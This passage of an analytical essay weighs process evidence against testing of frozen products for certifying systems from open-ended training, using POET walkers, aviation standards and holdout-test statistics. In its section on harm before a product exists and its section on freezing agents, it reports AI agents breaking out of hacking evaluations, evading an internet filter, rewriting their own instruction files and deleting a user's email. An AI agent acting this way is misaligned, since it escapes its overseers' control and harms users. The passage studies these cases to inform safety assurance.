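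The rules would be limits on the run. For POET, a developer could fix the largest permitted stump and gap, the total computing time, and the events that stop the run. An assessor could then check every course in the log against these limits. Limits are much easier to state when a course is a short list of numbers than when, as in OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes each environment as program code. Under tight limits, however, training may run out of new challenges, as the original POET did with its few kinds of obstacle.

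To learn how much the results vary, the developer could repeat the whole run with new seeds. Call a run bad if any product the developer would release from it turns out to be unacceptable, and let p be the true share of bad runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all turn out well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose 20 runs all yield acceptable products. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

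$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

So 20 successes out of 20 are still consistent with up to 13.9% of runs being bad. To lower that limit to 1%, the developer would need 299 runs with no bad ones. At about ten days each, 299 POET runs would occupy the same machine for more than eight years. For large language models, even a second training run may be unaffordable.

The bound is also per training run, not per hour of use, so it isn't comparable to aviation's figure of one failure in a billion flight hours. If a manufacturer installs one run's walker in every machine it sells, a 1% chance of a bad run means a 1% chance that the whole fleet has the same fault.

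Splitting one run into copies, as Ecoffet and colleagues propose, would take less computation than separate runs because the copies share the early part, but it only tests how much the results vary after the split. Suppose one run in five goes wrong in the first half in a way that spoils the products whatever happens later, and nothing else ever goes wrong. A developer who splits a single run into 20 copies at the halfway point has an 80% chance of seeing 20 good results, while 20 separate runs would all turn out well only about 1% of the time. Splitting is more useful for finding out when a trait became settled. If copies made at iteration 1,000 end with different gaits and copies made at iteration 5,000 all end with the same one, the assessor knows to read the log between those iterations most carefully.

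Rerun statistics apply only to the training setup that produced them. A new simulator or a different reward could change the share of bad runs, so the reruns would have to start again. EASA similarly requires that an established DO-178B process has not changed significantly if a company wants to reuse it.

Rerun statistics can't replace product evidence, because they consist of product evidence from many runs. Someone has to examine the products of each of the 20 runs to judge whether they are acceptable. If the examination misses a certain kind of fault, all 20 runs may produce it and still count as successes. The statistics do add information about the next run, which is useful to an authority that wants to approve a training setup once and accept its products for years, but much less useful to one with only one walker to approve.

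### Checking that a run took place

A certificate based on a training run's records is worthless if the developer made them up. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to check them. During training, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals, along with the order of the data and the settings. A verifier then picks some of the intervals, starting with those in which the weights changed most, repeats the training from one saved point to the next, and checks that the result is close to what the developer saved. This takes a fraction of the original work, and the researchers hoped that forging a believable record would take at least as much work as training honestly.

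The verifier has to accept weights that are only close to the recorded ones, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and an honest repeat rarely produces exactly the same weights. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) exploited this allowance to forge records with less computation than training requires. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the need for the allowance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Their method controls the rounding so that different types of graphics processor produce identical weights, but it makes training slower.

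POET suits this kind of check because its courses and random perturbations come from seeds. If the developer has logged the seeds, a verifier can repeat any training step. A run that relies on an outside language model, as Habitats does, is harder to verify. The verifier can take the model's stored replies as given and check that the rest of the run follows from them, but can't confirm that the model gave those replies.

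A genuine record doesn't show that the run was good or that it was the only one. A developer could do 30 runs, discard ten with bad products, and submit genuine records of the other 20. The authority can prevent this by choosing the seeds itself and asking for the result from every one.

### A reasoned account of what training should produce

Evan Hubinger (2021), in *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, bases confidence in the process on an argument instead of a record or a count. He asks developers to state a *training goal*, which describes the kind of algorithm they want the model to end up with and why it would be safe and useful. He also asks for a *training rationale*, which explains why this training should produce such an algorithm. Good scores aren't enough to establish this, because quite different algorithms can score equally well.

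For a walker, the goal might be a network that reads the ground ahead and adjusts its steps, rather than one that has learned the layout of a single course. Part of the rationale would be constraints the network can't escape. For instance, it receives no reading of its position along the course, so it can't look up the right movement for each spot. The rest would be influences, such as practice on several courses, that make the desired result more likely but don't guarantee it.

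One objection is that a developer's account of what training will produce is least reliable for open-ended training, because the developer has to write it before knowing which tasks will appear. A walker rewarded for moving forward on flat ground learned to shuffle on its knees, though a sensible person might have expected it to stand up and walk. Ecoffet and colleagues give the broader example of evolution, which rewards only survival and reproduction but produced people who want other things and use birth control. Someone who fully understood evolution's rule would have had little reason to predict this.

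Hubinger's approach can survive the objection if the account claims less. The account can state what the training makes impossible, what it makes unlikely, and what result would prove the account wrong, without predicting the gait. The developer can then test these claims on reruns and split runs. The kneeling walker would have refuted the naive account within one run and shown the developer that flat ground was not enough. An account that has passed such tests has an advantage over a bare count of 20 successes, because it gives some grounds for expecting the next run to go well too.

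At present, though, the explanations are weak. It is easy to establish limits on what a small network can sense, but no existing theory of training could support an equally firm claim about what goals a large model will develop. An authority could reasonably require a training rationale, as it requires a plan under DO-178C, and use it to decide what to examine. It could not reasonably accept a product based on the rationale alone.

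### Harm before there is a product

The strongest reason to regulate the process is that training and evaluation can themselves do damage, however good the finished product is. Testing the product cannot prevent damage done before it existed.

POET's walkers learn partly by falling over, which is harmless in simulation but would sometimes break real machines. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search can find good designs without ever trying a catastrophic one, and how much more effort that would take. They suggest a simple benchmark: discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing a controller that crashes the robot into a wall. This is difficult because the search is meant to try unfamiliar things, yet it must recognise a dangerous candidate before running it.

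In 2020 they thought that open-ended search in the real world was too expensive, so many of the near-term risks would probably come later, when people moved products from simulation into the real world. AI agents that use real computers have weakened that assumption. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools.

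One of these incidents happened during evaluation and the other during training. Neither depended on open-ended training, but open-ended training makes the problem harder because the developer doesn't know what tasks the agents will work on. A list of forbidden actions written for the first tasks may not fit later ones, but limits on what the agents can reach, such as a network with no outside connection, apply whatever the task.

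The same month, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which applies to training the kind of explicit argument that Rushby favours for aircraft software. A safety case for an open-ended run would have to show that the agents can't escape their enclosure, that somebody would notice if they did, and that the developer could stop them in time. The developer can show all this without predicting what the run will discover, so the unpredictability that defeats learning assurance is much less of an obstacle. The developer can also test the enclosure and the alarms before the run begins.

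An aviation authority can let a prototype make test flights, with restrictions on where it flies and who is on board, long before deciding whether the design is fit to carry passengers. An authority could license an open-ended training run in the same way, without deciding whether any walker it produced was fit for use.

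## The case for certifying the frozen product

An authority that has licensed a training run still has to decide, once the run is over, whether a particular walker may go into use. The view that it can decide this by examining the walker rests on four premises:

1. Freezing a product gives the assessor a fixed object.
2. The harm a product does in use depends on what it does, not on its history.
3. An assessor can examine what it does.
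4. The examination can be thorough enough for the intended use.

If all four are true, the authority doesn't need to know how the training went. Whether an examination can be thorough enough depends on how much tests can show, whether anyone can prove that a trained network is safe, and whether training can leave something in the product that the examination would miss. The answer may differ between a policy and an artifact such as a proof. The claims about freezing and history are more basic, because if either were false, even a perfect examination would leave the authority unsure whether the product was safe.

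### Baby walkers and pacemakers

*On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) argues for product evidence using the example of a baby walker, a wheeled frame that lets infants move around before they can walk. If regulators certified baby walkers the way they certify software, the manufacturer would submit its requirements, design reviews, an account of its manufacturing process, and its own test results. Real regulators are extremely unlikely to look at how the manufacturer developed the walker. They check the materials, publish tests designed for baby walkers, and run those tests themselves. One test in an American standard measures the force needed to tip over a walker that has stopped against an obstacle. Another imitates a child leaning out. For pacemaker software, however, regulators use generic standards about the development process.

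Wassyng and colleagues compare relying on process evidence to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. A good process offers a statistical guarantee that a company's products are usually good, but a patient needs to know about a particular pacemaker. When an experiment fails to confirm a scientific prediction, either the experiment was faulty or the theory was false. A prediction based on process evidence can also fail because the evidence was true of the company's work in general but not of that product.

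Tests give statistical evidence too. An assessor who runs a POET walker on a thousand random courses learns roughly how often it falls, not that it will never fall. But the thousand courses are a sample of situations for one walker, while 20 reruns of POET are a sample of runs, and even if all 20 went well, 13.9% of runs could still be bad. The complaint is stronger against open-ended training than against the software Wassyng and colleagues had in mind, because POET's walkers differ from run to run, while a company that follows the same process for each new pacemaker will probably get fairly similar programs.

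The baby walker is less useful as a guide to how thoroughly a product can be examined. A frame that withstands a hard push will withstand a gentler one, so a few tests cover a whole range of pushes. Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that software lacks this continuity, and give this as one reason why software engineers turned to process evidence. Another is that engineers have never agreed on what to measure in a program.

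Even for baby walkers, the two tipping tests were far from sufficient. Both use a stationary walker, so they could not show whether a child would fall down an unprotected staircase. The standard now also includes tests with moving walkers. Canada eventually banned baby walkers. Wassyng and colleagues think product testing helped the Canadian regulator decide this, because the regulator could be confident that the walkers met their requirements and that the problem was the idea of the product itself.

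Wassyng and colleagues also concede that certifiers can't ignore the process completely. A developer would still have to supply documents such as formal requirements, a design and test reports, as if it had followed an idealised process. The certifier would judge these documents and the software, but not the quality of the real process. They compare this approach to earlier advice by the software engineers Parnas and Clements to "fake" a rational design process.

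Canada's nuclear regulator came close to working this way when the operator of the Darlington power station redesigned its reactor shutdown software. The regulator commented on the process beforehand, but it mainly evaluated a set of documents agreed in advance, including a mathematical check of the design against the requirements. Once the work was finished, the regulator picked a slice of the system and had the developers explain it step by step.

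Certifying the frozen product would suit open-ended training, where the requirements may be written after the product exists, because nobody would have to pretend that the requirements had guided the training run.

### What a product's history can change

Suppose two manufacturers install networks with exactly the same weights. One got them from a POET run and the other copied the numbers from a stolen file. If the machines are otherwise identical, they will take the same steps on the same ground and trip over the same stump. Write B for everything the product would do in every situation it may meet, and H for its history. Then

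$$P(\text{harm} \mid B, H) = P(\text{harm} \mid B)$$

Someone who knew B would learn nothing more about the danger from H. This is a good argument for the premise that history doesn't matter, but no assessor of a complex product knows B. What the assessor has is some evidence E, such as a thousand test results, and in general

$$P(\text{harm} \mid E, H) \neq P(\text{harm} \mid E)$$

Two walkers may have equally good test results even though one of them trained only on smooth ground. If the tests included few rough courses, the training log gives the assessor a reason to worry about that walker. The log doesn't change what the walker will do, but it helps the assessor predict it. People who want process evidence can therefore accept the premise in full. They disagree with Wassyng and colleagues about how close an examination can come to B.

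Training history can also matter because someone who knows it can exploit it. Suppose the developer of a walker noticed during training that a certain pattern of stumps always trips it, and later wants it to fall. An identical walker from an honest developer would trip on the same pattern but is much less likely to meet it. The equation then fails because the history changes which situations the walker is likely to face. The assessor can guard against this by requiring the walker to cope with every course in its operating domain, however unlikely, but that is much harder to show than a low average rate of falls.

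### Tools that developers don't have to qualify

Aviation relies heavily on process evidence for the software that flies, but it treats the tools used to make that software differently. A developer *qualifies* a tool by showing, under the companion standard DO-330, that it can be trusted to do part of the work that DO-178C requires. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an unofficial paper from a user group of the two industry bodies behind the standards, explains that a developer must qualify a tool that could put an error into the software unless someone independently verifies the tool's output.

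Most projects don't qualify their compiler, because tests of the finished software check the compiler's output. A tool that turns diagrams into source code for Level A software has to meet all 76 objectives in DO-330 if nobody reviews the code, but it needs no qualification if reviewers check the code against the diagrams. In these cases, aviation standards require evidence about how the code was produced only when evidence from the code itself is missing.

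Most tools that do need qualification only check software and can't change it. They belong to the lowest qualification level, which has 14 objectives, and their developers don't have to supply any information about how they built the tools. The Forum calls this "a full black box approach".

The Forum's paper doesn't discuss machine learning, but a training run is a lot like a code generator. POET's program writes the weights that go into the machine, so it can introduce errors. By the same logic, a manufacturer would have to qualify POET or verify the walker.

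Qualifying POET would achieve very little. A developer qualifies a code generator by showing that the code it writes matches the diagrams it was given. No comparable check exists for POET, because its inputs don't determine what a correct walker is. The program could copy courses, perturb weights and transfer walkers exactly as its designers specified, and still produce a walker that shuffles on its knees.

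Verifying the walker is the better option, but it is stricter than it sounds. Pothon, in *Dissimilar tools*, points out that the checks on an unqualified tool's output must satisfy every objective that applies to that output. For source code, these include comparing the code with the low-level requirements, which nobody can do with a list of weights. A compiler is exempt partly because people have already reviewed the source code it compiles. A neural network has no equivalent reviewed source, so a walker that passed every test would still not meet the present objectives. The rule for tools is a good precedent for relying on product evidence, but an authority would need new objectives suited to networks to apply it to training.

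Certifying the frozen product would also require examining the simulator. If the simulated ground has too much grip, a walker may pass tests that it would fail on a real floor. DO-330 covers tools that could fail to detect an error, so the manufacturer would have to qualify the simulator or confirm its results another way, such as on a real machine.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Aviation has a candidate for what a new list might contain. In 2015 the FAA invited specialists to a workshop to boil down the existing objectives for systems, software and hardware. The result was the *Overarching Properties*, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains for NASA. A product should get approval if it has three properties:

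- **Intent.** The written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the people who need it want.
- **Correctness.** The product does what the description requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity.** Any part of the product that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use POET's flat-ground walker in a warehouse. Intent would fail if the description of the walker's intended behavior left out the warehouse's ramps. Correctness would fail if the description covered ramps but the walker fell on one. Innocuity applies to abilities the warehouse doesn't need. This walker learned to jump over stumps before it returned to flat ground, so the assessor would want to know whether a false rangefinder reading could make it jump next to a person.

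None of the three properties is defined by how the developer made the product. Holloway illustrates this with an infallible oracle called Quinn. If Quinn confirmed that some landing software had all three properties, an authority could approve it without knowing anything about the development process or the developers' competence. No such oracle exists, and Holloway expects that, without substantial breakthroughs, assessors will still need insight into the process to judge whether a product has the properties. The proposal also requires the developer to define and follow a process for ensuring that the product has them.

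The working group had difficulty writing rules for that judgement. It tried criteria for assessing the product directly, and criteria for assessing whether a developer's process would reliably yield products with the properties. Case studies in 2018 showed deficiencies in both. The group then turned to explicit arguments, in which the developer explains why it believes a product has each property.

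The Overarching Properties are still only a proposal. According to *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a research report for the FAA, the agency and NASA are considering them as a basis for approving software that current standards can't handle. The report presents arguments for a hypothetical Level A system in which neural networks process camera images and help to steer an aircraft towards the centre line after touchdown.

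These arguments soon included process evidence again. The argument for intent sets conditions on the training data, because what a network learns from its data takes the place of detailed requirements. The argument for correctness sets conditions on the training process. Innocuity was the most difficult to argue, since nobody can identify the part of a network that a given requirement doesn't need. Paul and colleagues therefore count any output that could contribute to a failure of the larger system as a failure condition, even if it is an ordinary mistake on an unfamiliar image. The network can't detect such mistakes, so they use three copies of the vision system and have the flight management system report a failure when all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

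Data was also a problem in an earlier trial on a neural network that monitors a backup battery. Daw and Holloway report in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the developers could establish innocuity, but doubts about how representative the data was kept them from fully establishing intent or correctness. The Overarching Properties describe well what a certificate for a frozen product should guarantee, but so far the people applying them to networks have still wanted to know about the training.

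### Later products from the same run

Sheth and colleagues object to certifying open-ended AI only once, because they think its safety changes over time, and they express the objection as a formula. They write h(A) for the harm that an artifact A does and M_t for what an observer knows at time t, using "artifact" for any output of the system. The risk of a future artifact, as the observer estimates it at time t, is

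$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t\,]$$

With ε as the largest acceptable risk, certification fails when

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^{*}:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^{*}}) > \epsilon$$

The two inequalities describe different artifacts: one future artifact looks safe enough, but a later one does not. The first could be the upright walker that POET moved to the flat course at iteration 1,175, and the second some walker from iteration 5,000. The later walker may be dangerous, but that doesn't change the earlier one if the manufacturer has already taken it out of training and frozen it. The assessor can also examine the earlier walker instead of forecasting its risk.

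The formula is a good reason not to let a certificate carry over from one product to the next. If the manufacturer keeps running POET and ships an improved walker every month, each walker is a new product and needs its own evidence, even though they all came from the same run.

A certificate for a single frozen product can also go out of date. For that to happen, the estimated risk of the same walker A has to rise between an earlier time s and a later time u:

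$$R_s(A) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_u(A) > \epsilon, \qquad s<u$$

The assessor might discover a fault that the tests missed, or the warehouse might install a new kind of floor. Ordinary machines have the same problems, and authorities deal with them through incident reports, recalls and limits on use. These problems don't depend on whether the training was open-ended.

### What has to stay fixed

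All of this assumes that the walker in the warehouse is the same as the one that was tested. The FAA makes a similar distinction in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, which calls for separate assurance methods for *learned* AI, which is static in use, and *learning* AI, which keeps adapting. The FAA warns that learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its "original safety profile", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Some products don't fit neatly into either category. A manufacturer has to freeze whatever the product's behaviour depends on, and how much that is varies between products.

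The simplest policy is a lookup table, which lists one action for each possible input. For example, a collision-avoidance system might look up the distance and speed of another aircraft and find the instruction "climb". The list is finite, so an assessor could in principle read every entry. The manufacturer has to freeze both the entries and the code that turns sensor readings into a place in the table. If an engineer changes the units in that code from feet to metres, the advice is wrong even though every entry stays the same.

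**A feedforward network.** Daw and Holloway mention a case study in which a neural network imitates a collision-avoidance table of this kind. POET's walkers also have networks that compute each action from the current input alone:

$$a_t = f_\theta(o_t)$$

where o is the input, a the action and θ the weights. With θ fixed, the same 24 numbers always lead to the same four motor commands. But an assessor can't read the network entry by entry, and the weights are only part of what has to stay fixed. In the runway system, software processes each camera image before the network receives it. Paul and colleagues warn that if this processing differs in flight from what it was during verification, any property the developer has verified may no longer hold. They also want the developer to verify the network twice, once after training and again on the aircraft's own computer or a suitable substitute.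 Some policies choose among actions at random, in which case the manufacturer has to freeze the rule for choosing, and the assessor can check only how often each action comes up.

The walker's body may change even if its network doesn't. A worn knee motor changes the sensor readings and therefore the gait. The manufacturer can't prevent wear, but it can include a stated amount of wear in the operating domain and test the walker with that much wear.

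**An agent that adapts with fixed weights.** DeepMind's AdA, from 2023, trained in a simulated three-dimensional world on a huge variety of tasks, which a program selected to suit its current ability. In use, AdA gets several tries at a task it has never seen, and it can improve from one try to the next although its weights no longer change. It manages this by remembering what it saw, what it did and what reward r it received:

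$$a_t = f_\theta(o_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The function f is as fixed as a walker's network. An assessor who gives AdA the same sequence of experiences from the same starting point will get the same action, or the same odds for each action. Freezing therefore still gives a fixed object, but a much larger one. If a sensor can give ten different readings, a network without memory has ten cases to check. After 100 steps, an agent with memory could have received any of 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of readings. The agent might do well on its first try at a task but badly after several misleading tries, and an assessor who tested only first tries would miss this.

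For an agent like AdA, the manufacturer has to freeze the weights, the memory's initial contents, how far back it reaches, and the rule for clearing it. AdA's memory lasts across attempts at one task and then resets. If a manufacturer let the memory carry over between tasks, the agent could reach states that nobody had tested, even with the same weights. Clearing the memory more often would make the agent easier to examine but less able to adapt.

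Sheth and colleagues describe a reported incident with OpenClaw, a language-model agent that people connect to their own accounts. The agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the text file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Freezing the language model's weights would not have prevented this, because the change was in the text file. The manufacturer would also have had to stop the agent from writing to that file.

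In the other incident, a user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and lost this instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's email. Locking the file would not have helped, because the incident didn't depend on a change to it. The software that condenses the memory is part of the product, so the manufacturer has to freeze it too, and the assessor has to test the agent after long use as well as at the start. A safer design would store such an instruction outside the memory that the software condenses.

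An agent that uses tools has more parts to freeze. According to Sheth and colleagues, OpenClaw's public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days of launch, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. A certificate for the agent would have to list the permitted tools, their versions and what each one may do, and a user who installed another tool would have a product that no one had examined. The manufacturer can't freeze a live website or another company's search engine. It has to either treat what they return as part of the operating domain, which may then be far too large to test, or certify a guard that limits what the agent can do in response.

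An agent's long-term memory is an input if the agent only looks up facts in it, and an assessor can then test how the agent responds to different contents, as with AdA. The memory is part of the product if the agent can store new instructions there and follow them later, because the agent can then become a different product after every task. In that case, Sheth and colleagues' objection applies in full, even though training has ended.

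## What testing shows, and how knowledge of the process adds to it

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use one of POET's walkers in a warehouse. The walker is frozen, its network has no memory, and the operating domain limits the slopes, gaps and rough ground it may meet. The authority writes a program that draws courses at random from this domain, in the proportions expected in the warehouse, and runs the walker on 2,995 of them. The walker crosses them all without falling. These courses are *holdout tests*, test cases that had no influence on training or on the choice of the product.

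### A perfect score

The result doesn't show that the walker never falls, but it does limit how often it can fall. Write p for the probability that it falls on a randomly drawn course. If the courses are independent, it crosses n of them without a fall with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a walker that falls on one course in a thousand,

$$(1-0.001)^{2995} \approx 0.05$$

A walker that falls more often than this has an even smaller chance of a perfect score. The authority can therefore be 95% confident that p is below one in a thousand. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a general rule for a product that passes all n tests. With δ for the accepted chance of being wrong,

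$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests. The same calculation applied to 20 good training runs, but courses take far fewer resources than runs.

Langford writes about classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes, but his proof requires only tests that end in success or failure. The formula does not depend on how the developer made the product, so a walker from POET and a walker that an engineer programmed by hand would both need 2,995 test courses. This makes the result useful to anyone who wants to certify a frozen product of open-ended training, however strange the training was.

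The formula assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the conditions of use, which, as Langford points out, nobody can verify. The authority has to count whole courses, not single steps, because each step depends on the one before. It also has to test conditions in the proportions in which they occur in use. If the warehouse later installs a type of ramp that the program never drew, the 2,995 passes are no evidence about that ramp.

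An average can also hide a weakness. Suppose one course in 2,000 has two gaps close together, and the walker always falls there. Its overall rate of falls is within the limit, and it has a 22% chance of a perfect score. A machine whose daily route includes such a pair of gaps would fall every day. The authority could easily generate 2,995 courses with double gaps, but it would have to think of doing so. A training log that contained no double gaps would be a good reason to try them.

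Langford also warns against calculating the variance of test results and assuming a bell curve around the average, as many researchers do. After a perfect score the variance is zero, so this method gives a margin of error of zero, as if the tests had proved that the walker never falls.

### One failure in a billion hours

For the failures that aviation calls catastrophic, the tolerable rate is one in a billion flight hours. With λ for the failure rate per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is about e^(−λT), so 95% confidence requires

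$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \times 10^{9}\ \text{hours}$$

That is about 340,000 years for one machine running day and night. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, instead calculate how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, they get 1,141,550 years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units. They add that cost rarely allows more than ten units.

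Running tests faster than real time helps with systems that sit idle between inputs. If a program receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing falls to 16 days. Flight control software receives about ten inputs a second or more, so the tester has almost no idle time to skip.

Testing is easier to speed up in simulation. A manufacturer with 1,000 computers, each simulating 1,000 hours of walking per hour, could simulate three billion hours in about four months. But the result would apply only to simulated floors. If a real floor differs from the simulated one in a way that trips the walker once in a million hours, no amount of simulation will reveal it. To rule out such differences by testing alone, the manufacturer would have to run real machines for billions of hours.

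Each time the walker falls, the developer retrains it on that course, and the falls become rarer. The developer might hope to save time by extrapolating this trend. Software engineers have tried the same idea with *reliability growth models*, which predict a program's failure rate from how quickly its failures became rarer as programmers fixed bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if the trends continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

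Estimates of what testing can show in practice are much lower. Rushby's *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?* (2006) puts the limit at about one failure in 10,000. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) gives a range of one failure in 1,000 to one in 10,000 hours before a system enters service. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

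These estimates are too pessimistic for simulated walkers. Showing that a walker falls on fewer than one in 10,000 courses takes about 30,000 courses. POET runs 512 copies of a walker for every training step, so the test would take about as much computation as 59 training steps. The real limit is how well the simulator matches the warehouse. Testing may well be enough if a fall would only break a crate, but not if it could kill somebody.

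### Choosing among a thousand walkers

The calculation for 2,995 courses also assumes that the authority tested one walker. Open-ended training can produce hundreds or thousands of walkers, and the developer may want to keep the best.

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 walkers on the authority's 2,995 courses, and every one of them really falls on two courses in a thousand, twice the permitted rate. Each has a small chance of a perfect score:

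$$(1-0.002)^{2995} \approx 0.0025$$

With 1,000 walkers, about 2.5 will pass by luck on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 92%. If the developer shows the authority one of these and doesn't mention the others, the authority will see a perfect score and approve a walker it should have rejected.

The authority can correct for this by making the test longer. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total chance of a mistake at 5%, the authority can allow each of the 1,000 walkers a 0.005% chance of passing wrongly. The number of tests becomes

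$$n = \frac{\ln(1{,}000/0.05)}{-\ln(1-0.001)} \approx 9{,}900$$

The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A thousand candidates need only about 3.3 times as many tests as one candidate, and a million need about 16,800 tests. This slow growth helps open-ended training because it produces so many candidates.

The allowances don't have to be equal. Langford's version of the correction lets the developer divide the 5% in any way, as long as it chooses the split before seeing the results. A developer with one clear favourite could give it half the total and divide the rest equally among the other 999. The favourite would need to pass only about 3,700 courses, while each of the others would need to pass about 10,600.

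The correction needs to count only the walkers tested on the authority's holdout courses. POET may have trained and discarded thousands of others, but 2,995 passes are enough if the developer chose one walker by its scores on the training courses and tested only that one on the holdout courses.

### When test results get back into training

The correction for 1,000 candidates works only if the test results weren't used to create the candidates. Suppose the developer has a copy of the 9,900 courses. It runs a walker, notes where it falls, trains it on those courses, and repeats this until the walker crosses all 9,900. The final score is perfect, but because the walker has practised on the test, we can't tell from the score whether it learned to cross double gaps in general or only the particular ones it met.

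The number 1,000 is no longer correct. With different courses in the test, the walker would have fallen in different places, trained on different ground and ended with different weights. The correction would have to cover every walker that training could have produced in response to any set of results. If the network has 3,000 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, there are 2⁹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and the formula requires more than 66 million courses.

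The harm feedback does depends on how much the developer learns from it. Langford describes a method that counts the choices a learning program makes in response to data, and similar counting works here. Suppose the authority keeps its courses secret and tells the developer only whether each walker passed. The developer has decided in advance how it will retrain after a failure, tries up to ten walkers and stops at the first pass. Only ten walkers are then possible, because each new attempt follows the same answer, "failed", so about 5,300 courses are enough.

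If the authority also gives each failed walker one of ten grades, the developer can retrain differently for each grade. The tenth walker may depend on the grades of the nine before it, so more than a billion walkers are possible, and the test needs about 23,800 courses. If the authority reveals the courses, it should generate new ones.

If a program generates the courses, making new ones takes little effort, so the authority could use a fresh set for every submission. The developer could then learn from one test without invalidating the next. The number of submissions would still matter, because a developer that kept trying would eventually pass by luck.

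An authority that wants to judge only the frozen walker therefore still needs two facts about the process: how many walkers took the test, and whether the test courses stayed unseen. It can establish both by running the tests itself and keeping a list of submissions. Because both facts are about the testing, it needs no record of how POET trained the walker. People who, like Wassyng and colleagues, want certifiers to judge the product and not the developer's actual process concede little by accepting that these facts are needed.

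### Probability of perfection

Knowledge of the training becomes more valuable when the required failure rate is too low to confirm by testing. An assessor who can't show that a product fails less than once in a billion hours may still have grounds to believe that it has no faults at all. Rushby credits this idea to Bertolini and Strigini and to Littlewood, who proposed that the claim made for critical software should be that it is perfect. The assessor's *probability of perfection* is the probability that the product will never fail in its operating domain.

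Software is correct if it does what its written requirements specify, and perfect if it does what they should have specified. For example, the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX was correct but far from perfect.

Perfect software never fails, so all the risk comes from the possibility that it is imperfect:

$$P(\text{fail}) \le P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{fail} \mid \text{imperfect})$$

Rushby uses this formula to compare two industries. Nuclear regulators assume that the software of a reactor's protection system is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1. They require extensive random testing to show that the software fails less than once in a thousand demands. If they accepted that modest assurance gave a 90% chance of perfection, the tests would only have to show that it fails less than once in a hundred demands. By Langford's formula, that takes 299 failure-free tests instead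 of 2,995.

Aviation does the reverse. It assumes that imperfect software will certainly fail, so the second factor is 1 and the claim depends entirely on the first, the probability of imperfection. For Level A software to meet the target of one failure in a billion hours, that probability would have to be about one in a billion.

Rushby doesn't believe that DO-178B achieves this. He estimates one failure in 10 million hours, and tests of complete aircraft probably establish an upper limit of one in a thousand. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a probability of imperfection of about one in 10,000. That would still be a remarkable achievement for a development process.

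Rushby admits that this sketch of the argument simplifies a lot. For example, it passes over the fact that the two factors are different kinds of probability. How often an imperfect program fails is a fact about the program and its surroundings. The probability that it is imperfect measures an assessor's doubt, because the program already either has a fault or doesn't. Habli and colleagues make the same distinction between a required failure rate and confidence in the evidence that the rate is met. They argue that a developer who offers confidence in place of a measured rate has to justify why that confidence is high enough for the required rate.

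### Adding test results to a prior belief

An assessor who starts with some belief that the walker is perfect can update it with test results by Bayes' rule. But the assessor also needs to say how likely each possible failure rate is if the walker is imperfect. Few assessors could say how likely they think it is that the walker falls once in 500 courses, or once in 50,000. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this problem by assuming whichever of these beliefs lead to the worst conclusion.

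Let t be the probability that the walker is perfect, judged before the tests. If it is imperfect and falls with probability p, it passes n courses with probability x = (1 − p)ⁿ, and 2n courses with probability x². Given that it has passed n courses, the chance that it will pass n more is

$$\frac{t+(1-t)\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]}{t+(1-t)\,\mathbb{E}[x]}$$

where E is the average over the assessor's unknown beliefs about imperfect walkers. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average. So if a is the average of x, the chance is at least

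$$\frac{t+(1-t)\,a^2}{t+(1-t)\,a}$$

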